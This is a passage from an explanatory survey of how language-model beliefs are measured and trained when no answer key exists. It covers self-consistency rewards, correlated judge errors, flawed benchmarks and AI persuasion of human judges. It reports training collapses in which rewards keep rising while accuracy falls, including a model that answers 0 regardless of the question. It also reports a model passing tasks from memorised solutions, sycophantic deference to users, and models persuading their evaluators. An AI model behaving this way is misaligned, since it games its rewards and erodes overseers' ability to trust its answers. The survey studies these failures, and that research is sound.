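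Errors in measuring the prior push the score down. If an experimenter records a prior that is too high by 0.05, the recorded change will be too low by 0.05. Suppose a reasoner follows the martingale property perfectly, its priors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the experimenter's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the score comes out at

−0.05² / (0.2² + 0.05²) = −0.06.

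Errors of this size would more than hide the average entrenchment on forecasting questions. They cannot explain the positive scores, which may be too low. But He and colleagues ignored the sign when they compared scores with accuracy, so a negative score caused only by noise would have counted as a fault. An experimenter can remove most of this bias by measuring each prior twice, independently, and using one reading for b and the other to calculate Δ.

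The score is most useful for detecting problems. A value well above zero means that something is wrong with either the first impressions or the reasoning that follows. Checking how well calibrated the first impressions are on questions with known answers would help to show which.

### When is standing firm a merit?

Measuring how firmly a reasoner holds its beliefs also requires no right answers. Dies and colleagues' stability measure counts how often a belief survives when the model assumes other statements that it does not reject. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in stability, so the measure adds information beyond the probability. Beliefs about which country a city is in had an average stability of 0.88 in the typical model, compared with 0.71 for beliefs about what a drug treats. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually fragile in different models.

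Dies and colleagues tested these beliefs under social pressure by having a simulated user disagree with the model three times in a row. Less stable beliefs tended to move more, but in 24 of the 36 combinations of model and subject the margin of error included zero. They counted movement in either direction, even when a model became more confident after being challenged. They warn against treating stability as a score to maximise, because a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would be extremely stable.

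Whether a reasoner should give way to an objection depends on how strongly the objection indicates an error. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, and its user objects to 60% of wrong answers but only 20% of right ones. An objection divides the odds that the answer is right by 3, from 4 to 1.33, so the model's confidence should fall to about 57%. If the user objects equally often to right and wrong answers, the model's confidence should stay at 80%. Repeating the objection should make no further difference if the user would have repeated it whether or not the answer was right.

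The simulated user objected whatever the model had said, so the objections carried no information about the truth. Someone who knew how the experiment worked would not have changed their view. A model that believed the user was sincere could reasonably have changed its view after the first objection, though hardly after the second and third. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that gives reasonable weight to other people's opinions.

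An experimenter can do better by varying the evidence behind a challenge. A model should change its belief more in response to a relevant document from a reliable source than to disagreement alone, and the experimenter can check this without knowing whether the original belief was true. GPT-OSS-120B would probably do badly on such a test, since the gut feeling of a user who claimed no expertise disturbed its forecasts. Dies and colleagues say that separating fragility from proper responsiveness will require experiments that vary the relevance, reliability and strength of new information.

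Another method is to tell the model in one conversation that the user believes a statement and in another that the user doubts it. Suppose the model's credence is 0.60 when the user gives no opinion, 0.75 when the user believes the statement and 0.45 when the user doubts it. The gap between the two conversations is 0.30. If users are right 60% of the time on such questions, whichever side they take, their belief should multiply the odds by 1.5 and their doubt should divide them by 1.5. That would give credences of 0.69 and 0.50, so a gap of 0.19 is justified and the remaining 0.11 is undue deference. The experimenter can measure the gap without knowing whether the statement is true, but needs questions with checked answers to learn how often users are right.

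## What happens when a system is trained to agree with itself?

Developers usually teach a model to reason by rewarding it for matching known right answers. When they have none, they can reward it for agreeing with itself, on the assumption that true answers agree with one another more than false ones do. Relying on this assumption is riskier when training for agreement than when only measuring it, because training changes the model until its answers agree, whether or not they are true.

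### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM). The method starts with a model that has only been pretrained and a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems. A program searches for true and false labels that fit together according to the model, and developers then train the model on those labels.

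The search tries to maximize a score for the whole set of labelled claims, D:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, the program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden labels. I(D) counts contradictions between pairs of labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Two labels contradict each other if they mark different answers to the same problem as right, or if one ranks response A above response B and the other ranks B above A.

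Suppose a model has to label four claims as true or false: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. If the labels favour honesty and correct code, the concept of harmlessness explains all four, and the model can predict each label from the others. Labels that favour honesty and cheating are also logically consistent, but each is harder to predict from the others.

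Suppose, for example, that the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. With α at 50, the starting value Wen and colleagues use, the scores are about −21 and −139. A contradiction lowers the score by only a point or two. This does little to prevent contradictions, so the program needs a separate step to repair them.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program builds one up gradually:

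1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims involved and chooses the pair with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search continues.

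The last rule helps the search recover from a bad start. If a change lowers the score by 5 points, the program keeps it 61% of the time at the first step, but only about 2% of the time at the thousandth.

### How good are the labels?

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models with four tasks: checking mathematics solutions, checking answers to TruthfulQA questions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models trained on labels from different sources.

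| Task | Right answers or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Helpful replies | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Blog authors | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Without any training or examples, the models scored about 48% on mathematics, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on helpful replies. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability that training on their labels could not have reliably produced. The result for helpful replies is harder to interpret, because the "right" answers are the majority view of four people.

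When Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, the results were worse than with ICM's labels. The models' tolerance of bad labels therefore can't alone explain ICM's results. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

They also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons between replies, and trained a reward model, which scores replies, on those labels. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this reward model did as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. However, these scores came from another reward model. In a direct test of the reward models, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% on two hard sets of questions where most of the others were close to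 guessing.

ICM can find only concepts that the model already has. Wen and colleagues showed this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no way to know this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. The search can also end with the same label on every claim, which makes each label easy to predict. When they removed the consistency rule, this almost always happened with helpful replies but rarely on TruthfulQA. The rule for answers to a single problem would not fully prevent it, because it forbids labeling them all right but allows labeling them all wrong.

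### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train models on the test questions themselves, without the answer key. They sampled 64 answers to each question, treated the most common one as correct and rewarded the answers that matched it.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500, where the method did almost as well as training on the same questions with the right answers. The model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

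The method worked even when most of the majority answers were wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer correctly gets no reward because it differs from the majority answer, even though the majority answer is also wrong. Lucky hits were common because this model's wrong answers were widely scattered.

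This explanation is incomplete, because the few incorrect rewards may be the ones that matter. Suppose that 17 of 100 answers give the same wrong number, 8 give the right one, and the other 75 each give a different wrong number. Training rewards only the 17. The 75 are correctly denied a reward, so 75% of the rewards are correct, but every answer that training reinforces is wrong. If only two answers are possible, a wrong majority makes every reward incorrect, because all the wrong answers are rewarded and none of the right ones are.

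Some of the improvement may also have little to do with voting. The largest gains came from Qwen models, and Wen and colleagues note that even random rewards can raise Qwen's scores on standard tests. They attribute this to test questions in Qwen's training data and report no such effect for Llama. In the *TTRL* experiments, Llama 3.1 8B also improved, but by less. Its average across four tests rose from 26.8% to 35.0%.

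Other methods reward confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from equal, averaged over the answer. It reports that training on this reward alone matched training on right answers in mathematics. *No Free Lunch* (2025) explains that such rewards measure how concentrated a model's probabilities are. A model can concentrate them on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one.

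### Higher accuracy, worse credences

In a constructed example, a model answers 100 questions that each have two possible answers. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 30. If we treat the share of samples that give an answer as the model's credence in it, training towards the majority raises the credence in the more common answer on each question from 0.6 towards 1.

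| Credence in the majority answer | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of the majority answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (before training) | 54% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 62% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 1 (fully trained) | 70% | 70% | 0.30 |

Full training raises accuracy from 54% to 70% but worsens the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.30, because the model becomes certain of 30 wrong answers that it was unsure of before. A user who sampled several answers before training would have seen them disagree and known to be careful, but after training the samples agree even when they are wrong.

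If x is the model's credence in the majority answer, the Brier score is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x², which equals (x − 0.7)² + 0.21. The score is lowest when x is 0.7, the share of majority answers that are right, so training improves the credences until x reaches 0.7 and then makes them worse. A developer can't learn this share from the model's agreement with itself, and would have to check some answers to know when to stop.

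The majority answer was already right on 70% of the questions before any training, so in this example training only saves the work of sampling many answers and counting them. Zuo and colleagues report a larger benefit. One small model ended up more than 20 percentage points above its own original majority vote. That can't happen in the example because it assumes that the majority answers never change. In practice, training on one question can improve the model's answers to others.

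Collecting more votes does not solve the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard result that if each independent answer has more than a 50% chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of answers grows. If that chance is 60%, the majority is right 73% of the time with 9 answers and about 95% with 65. But on the 30 questions where the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong equally often, 73% of the time with 9 answers and about 95% with 65. The model therefore has to be right more than half the time on each question, not just on average.

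With few samples, the majority answer may also change from one set of samples to the next. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a narrow majority as a sign that the answer could change. This helps detect answers that won by chance, but not errors that the model makes consistently.

### Do the gains last?

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what repeated majority rewards do to a model. If a share p of its answers match the majority, one complete update changes the share to

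p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, a share of 0.6 becomes 0.75 after one update and more than 0.999 after ten. Real training takes smaller steps, but in the same direction as long as the majority answer stays the same. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion.

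He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer worked as well as rewarding it for correct answers. Later, the rewards kept rising while accuracy on other problems fell. Better settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps but did not prevent it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had found the same pattern, with a sudden jump in reward just as accuracy collapsed.

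*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a collapsed model. After 846 steps of majority rewards, Qwen2.5-3B gave the final answer 0 to science questions regardless of their content. On a chemistry problem, its written reasoning still reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it then answered 0 and received full reward because all its other attempts also answered 0. Judging this model's beliefs by its final answers would therefore miss what it could still work out.

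Confidence rewards fail in other ways. One such reward multiplies together the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores less than 0.0001. In He and colleagues' experiments, this reward made answers too brief. Rewards that average the model's certainty over the tokens made two versions of the model repeat themselves, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting kept working longest.

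He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This suggests that such training mostly strengthens existing preferences. It can still help with new problems, because when the model's most likely answer is already right, the model does better by giving it more consistently.

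The amount of training data also matters. Majority rewards caused collapse with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. He and colleagues also chose 32 problems on which almost all the majority answers were wrong. Training made the model agree with itself on wrong answers to those problems, yet its scores on two other sets of problems improved. A developer who looked only at the other sets would conclude that training had improved the model's beliefs and would miss the false ones it had strengthened.

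They suggest using the time until collapse to predict which models would gain most from training on correct answers. This method predicted the gains well for seven models, and they say it requires no correct answers. But they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of rewards match the true ones, which an experimenter can't measure without an answer key.

Several studies try to make these rewards safer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also requires agreement between answers to differently worded versions of a question. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if the agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) compares levels of certainty within and between answers instead of rewarding average certainty. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out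 that even with safeguards for majority voting, the reward still depends on the model's own answers. These safeguards can slow the reinforcement of a mistake, but they don't provide evidence that it is a mistake.

### What agreement may track instead of truth

Majority rewards favour the truth only if the model's most common answer is right. ICM favours it only if truth is the concept that makes the labels easiest to predict, but other concepts can make them equally predictable. If a misconception is widespread in the training text, a model could label claims by what most people believe, and those labels would predict one another. ICM's score of 90.9% on TruthfulQA is reassuring because the test's questions invite misconceptions, but its labels were less successful with a smaller Llama model.

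A model may also reproduce the opinion of a typical author. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a body of text by two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. Suppose the text is in two styles, and the first author wrote 70% of the text in one style while the second wrote 70% of the text in the other. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 when asked in the first style and 0.3 when asked in the second. Rewarding the majority answer could then make the model certain of the claim when asked in the first style and certain of its denial when asked in the second. Requiring agreement across styles would expose this conflict, but not an error that both authors shared.

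In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such features mislead label-free methods. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. It repeatedly relabels the claims, using its previous labels as examples. They also tested probes, some trained without labels and others trained on easy questions with known answers.

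In one test, the model had to tell correct mathematics solutions from incorrect ones, but the prompt said that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Features that are more prominent to the model therefore seem to reduce accuracy more.

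Another test used public statements that had both a fact-checker's verdict and a political leaning. With a prompt about whether the statements were true, all but one type of method produced labels that matched the political leaning better than the fact-checker's verdict. A developer who saw only that the labels were consistent would have no sign of this.

Unbalanced training data also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. No method that learned from those sets ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. A probe trained only on easy labelled questions reached 87% with Llama 3.1 70B but 67% with the 8B version. This matters for safety work because developers often have many harmless examples and few or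 no harmful ones.

The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would assign high confidence to the mathematics and low confidence to the politics, but every method assigned about the same confidence to both. Combining several probes, or mixing label-free training with easy labelled questions, sometimes helped but did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

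These tests covered only prompts and probes, and some of the data were artificial. ICM might do better, because Wen and colleagues designed mutual predictability partly to avoid the known failures of earlier probes. But the relabelling method relies on a similar idea and also failed. Canavan and colleagues stress that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because developers use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

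### Training for coherent probabilities

A developer could instead train a model to obey the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar credit Andrews with proposing that the Dutch book test be used in training as well as evaluation. Training would treat the size of the guaranteed profit as a penalty and adjust the model to reduce it. According to Dragonevskiy, Andrews ran no training experiments.

In Dragonevskiy's version, a "trader" looks for profitable sets of bets against the model's probabilities, including bets on the same claim in different formats. Checking every possible set is impractical, so the trader considers only a few related statements at a time. Dragonevskiy extends the dominance theorem of Predd and colleagues to show that moving to the nearest probabilities that pass this limited check improves the total Brier score, whatever the truth is.

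However, training may not move the model to the nearest coherent probabilities. In the earlier example, a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and its denial 0.4. The nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3, but 0.5 and 0.5 also removes the penalty, and so does 1 and 0. If the claim is true, moving to the uninformative 0.5 and 0.5 raises the sum of the squared errors from 0.20 to 0.50. If the claim is false, moving to the overconfident 1 and 0 raises it from 1.00 to 2.00. Paleka and colleagues had already found with their adjusted forecaster that better coherence on one check can come with worse forecasts.

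Both kinds of failure appeared in Dragonevskiy's experiments, on models with up to 7 billion weights. Training against the trader cut its guaranteed profit from betting on claims and their denials by a factor of about 100. Contrary to the theory's prediction, the improvement carried over to a more complex logical pattern not used in training. But half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers.

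Adding a term that rewards calibration prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy on the task. In Dragonevskiy's theory, this term relies on some claims whose truth someone can check, so the repaired method needs some labels. A comparison without the trader showed that the calibration term alone reduced the profit from denials by a factor of about 2.4, but that the improvement across formats came from the trader.

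The results are preliminary because they come from one researcher using small models. The method transferred only partly to the 7-billion-weight model, which became almost perfectly coherent but assigned nearly maximum confidence to most claims. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of this apparent coherence was really overconfidence, and does not claim that the training made the model state fewer falsehoods.

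## Where can an independent check come from, and how far can it be trusted?

Training a model to give consistent answers can increase its confidence in wrong ones, so its developers need a check from outside the model. The main candidates are later events, experiments, formal proof checkers, human experts and other models.

| Check | What it can judge | Time needed | How its errors could match the reasoner's |
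|---|---|---|---|
| Later events | Forecasts with a clear deadline | Days to decades | The forecast influences the event |
| Experiments | Claims about causes, or about whether something works | Seconds for a computer program, years for a drug | The reasoner chooses the test or interprets the result |
| Proof checkers | Whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions | Little, once someone has written the proof as code | The reasoner also writes the formal statement, and misunderstands the problem |
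| Human experts | Almost any claim in their field | Hours to months | They learned from the same sources, or the reasoner persuades them |
| Other models | Almost any written claim | Seconds to minutes | They trained on similar data |

### Independence is a matter of errors

Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. They agree on 68%, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If they always err together, they agree on every question and are right 80% of the time, so the second judge adds nothing.

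Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Let a be the share of questions each judge gets right, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The probability that both are right is a² + ρa(1 − a), and the probability that both are wrong is (1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a). With a at 0.8, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Right when they agree |
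|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 0.21 | 67% | 7% | 90% |
| 0.56 | 73% | 13% | 85% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the two middle correlations, which are averages measured for groups of language models acting as judges. Judges who never erred on the same question would do better than independent ones, because they would be right whenever they agreed.

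### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for those similarities.

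Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake, and this would affect the most accurate models most. But these errors are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of much newer models are strongly correlated. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies was better, using 400 pairs with trusted labels. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges with an error rate of 8% would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. When two of the models agree, they are therefore right about 95% of the time, only slightly more often than one model alone (92%). Two independent judges who agreed would be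 right 99% of the time.

Choosing a model from another company did not help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time.

Specialised questions can produce even more agreement on wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and it attributes many of these shared errors to attractive but wrong options. A model that answers consistently can still be making a shared error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of 46 graduate-level science questions wrong, and they tended to repeat their shared wrong answers when asked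 again. This sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

### What shared errors do to model judges

Developers often have one model grade another. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 four-option questions, and it accepts answers that match its own and rejects the rest. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on the other 20, where it gives the same wrong answer as the judge 12 times. The judge accepts 72 of the weaker model's answers, though only 60 are right. It would accept only 80 of a perfect model's answers, because it would reject the right answers to the 20 questions it got wrong.

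Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used real models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated models more accurate than itself. A developer who uses an older model to grade a better successor could therefore miss much of the improvement.

A panel of judges is a common remedy, on the theory that each judge's mistakes will be outvoted. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

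k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, or 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391). Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

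Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. The panel results from Colombian law also suggest that models share errors, and they do not depend on a human majority vote. In that panel, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

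Hossain and colleagues report that mixing leading models with small open ones gave the most independent information. They also claim that the mix gave the most accurate majority vote, but their figures support this on only one of two datasets. On the other dataset, the three leading models alone were right 93.3% of the time and the mixed panel 91.5%. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are also accurate enough. The safest advice in the paper is to have people carefully label a small set of examples and use it to measure which judges err together before relying on their votes.

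### Events and experiments

Forecasting contests score beliefs against what happens. Organisers ask about future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training. The outcome of an election or a storm also does not depend on how language models learn, which makes events the most independent check on most forecasts. People still have to write questions clearly enough that everyone will later agree on the answer.

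Detecting a small improvement takes many events, however. Suppose that each of a series of independent events has a 0.7 chance of happening. A forecaster who revises their credence from 0.6 to 0.7 improves their expected Brier score by 0.01. The revision improves the score by 0.07 when an event happens and worsens it by 0.13 when it does not, which is about 30% of the time. It takes about 340 questions before the expected gain is twice the typical chance error in the measured average. Related events provide less information, since one surprise can decide the outcomes of 20 questions about the same election.

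An experiment can give an answer sooner because the experimenter does not have to wait for the right circumstances to arise. Its independence depends on who designs it. The computer agents that tested their own programs accepted many wrong solutions because they had chosen the tests themselves. A developer can avoid this by having someone else choose the test before seeing the agent's work.

### What a proof checker certifies

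Mathematicians can check whether an argument is valid without waiting for outcomes or relying on opinion. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains that they can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then verifies that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The program itself could contain a mistake, but *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* notes that Lean has several independent kernels, the core programs that do the checking. An invalid proof would have to get past all of them.

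In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. Because the same error affected all three, they could not count as independent support for one another.

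OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It told reporters that an internal audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that nobody has yet checked in Lean.

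Human checking is much slower. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, and that he expects acceptance by mathematicians to take time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that its model took 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that writing the solution formally and checking it took another 17.

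Even after a proof has been checked, human readers still have to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, someone might want to prove a claim about certain prime numbers but mistakenly define them as even primes greater than 2. No such number exists, so any claim about all of them is true, and the checker will correctly accept a proof of it. This mistake is easy to see, but a research problem may involve dozens of definitions, and a conflict between two of them could have the same effect.

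A mathematician who trusts Lean can check a theorem's statement and the definitions behind it without following the whole proof, which saves a great deal of work. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results over 249 pages, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. But if the model that found a proof also wrote the formal statement, the same misunderstanding could affect both, so someone else should compare the formal statement with the intended one. Lean also cannot determine whether the assumptions describe the world. Only measurements can show how well the equations of fluid motion describe water, for example, even when a proof about those equations is correct.

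### When the accepted answer is wrong

Many tests use an answer key, and the key may contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed another 12, according to systems-analysis.ru.

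OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports similar trouble in a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model has to fix a fault in real software, and automatic tests decide whether it has succeeded. Three experts had independently reviewed every task in 2024. Engineers later re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the whole set. Some tests required details that the task had never mentioned. One imported a function by the name "get_annotation", so it rejected any solution that used a different name.

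The audit examined tasks that a model often failed, so it would mostly have missed tests that accept wrong solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

A better set of beliefs can score worse against a faulty answer key. Suppose the key lists a true statement as false. A model that raises its credence in the statement from 0.6 to 0.9 improves its real Brier score from 0.16 to 0.01, but its recorded score worsens from 0.36 to 0.81.

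The same thing can happen to a whole test. In a constructed example, an answer key to 100 yes-or-no questions has ten wrong answers, all based on a common misconception. The old model has the misconception and gets 80 of the other 90 questions right. The new model no longer has it and gets 82 of those 90 right.

| Model | Actually right | Right according to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 90 |
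| New | 92 | 82 |

The new model is 12 points better but appears to be 8 points worse. Such a reversal requires the key's errors to favour one model over the other. If a key is wrong at random on a share e of yes-or-no questions, a model with true accuracy a has an expected recorded accuracy of

e + a(1 − 2e).

With e at 0.1, accuracies of 80% and 92% become about 74% and 84%. The gap shrinks, but the better model still scores higher. This may have happened with FrontierMath, since backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

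The programming tests are more worrying, because some models had seen the tasks and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. To pass one of them, it had to add a setting that the instructions did not require, and its written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. On a faulty test of this kind, a model that has seen the answer can score higher than a model that is better at programming.

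Random errors in a key also distort training. If a reasoner has credence p in a statement and the key is wrong with probability e, the key marks the statement true with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. A proper scoring rule rewards the reasoner most for reporting that probability. When e is 0.1, a reasoner that is certain of a true statement does best by reporting 0.9. Training on such a key could therefore make a model less confident than it should be.

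### Questions with no answer in reach

An evaluator can partly check a forecast about 2036 before the outcome is known by comparing it with a better-informed forecast. Suppose two people forecast the same event now, and in 2030 a calibrated forecaster with more evidence gives it a probability of q. The current forecast p with the smaller squared gap, (p − q)², has the better expected Brier score. If q is 0.8, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.6 have squared gaps of 0.25 and 0.04, so the second is expected to score 0.21 better in 2036.

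Checking a forecast against a later forecaster's works only if the later forecaster is calibrated and does not share the earlier one's mistakes, so a new version of the same model would be a poor choice. Evaluators can also test a model on questions about next month, but success over a month is weak evidence of success over ten years, because different factors matter over the longer period. In the meantime, measures that don't require known outcomes can reveal some faults.

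Other questions never get an agreed answer. People may disagree about whether a policy is fair, for example, because they have different values. An evaluator can still score the factual parts separately, such as how the policy would affect rents. An evaluator can also score how well a model predicts what most people think, but that measures the model's knowledge of opinion, and a widespread opinion can be false.

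### Can a system persuade its judge?

Human experts learn differently from language models, so their errors start out more independent of the system's errors than another model's would be. That independence can disappear if the experts read the system's arguments before reaching their verdicts. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. An accepted answer is then 94% likely to be right. If skilful argument raises these rates to 95% and 60%, the judge accepts more right answers, but an accepted answer is only 86% likely to be right.

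*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or a model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

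Much of the models' advantage came from writing more in less time. In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the experimenters limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

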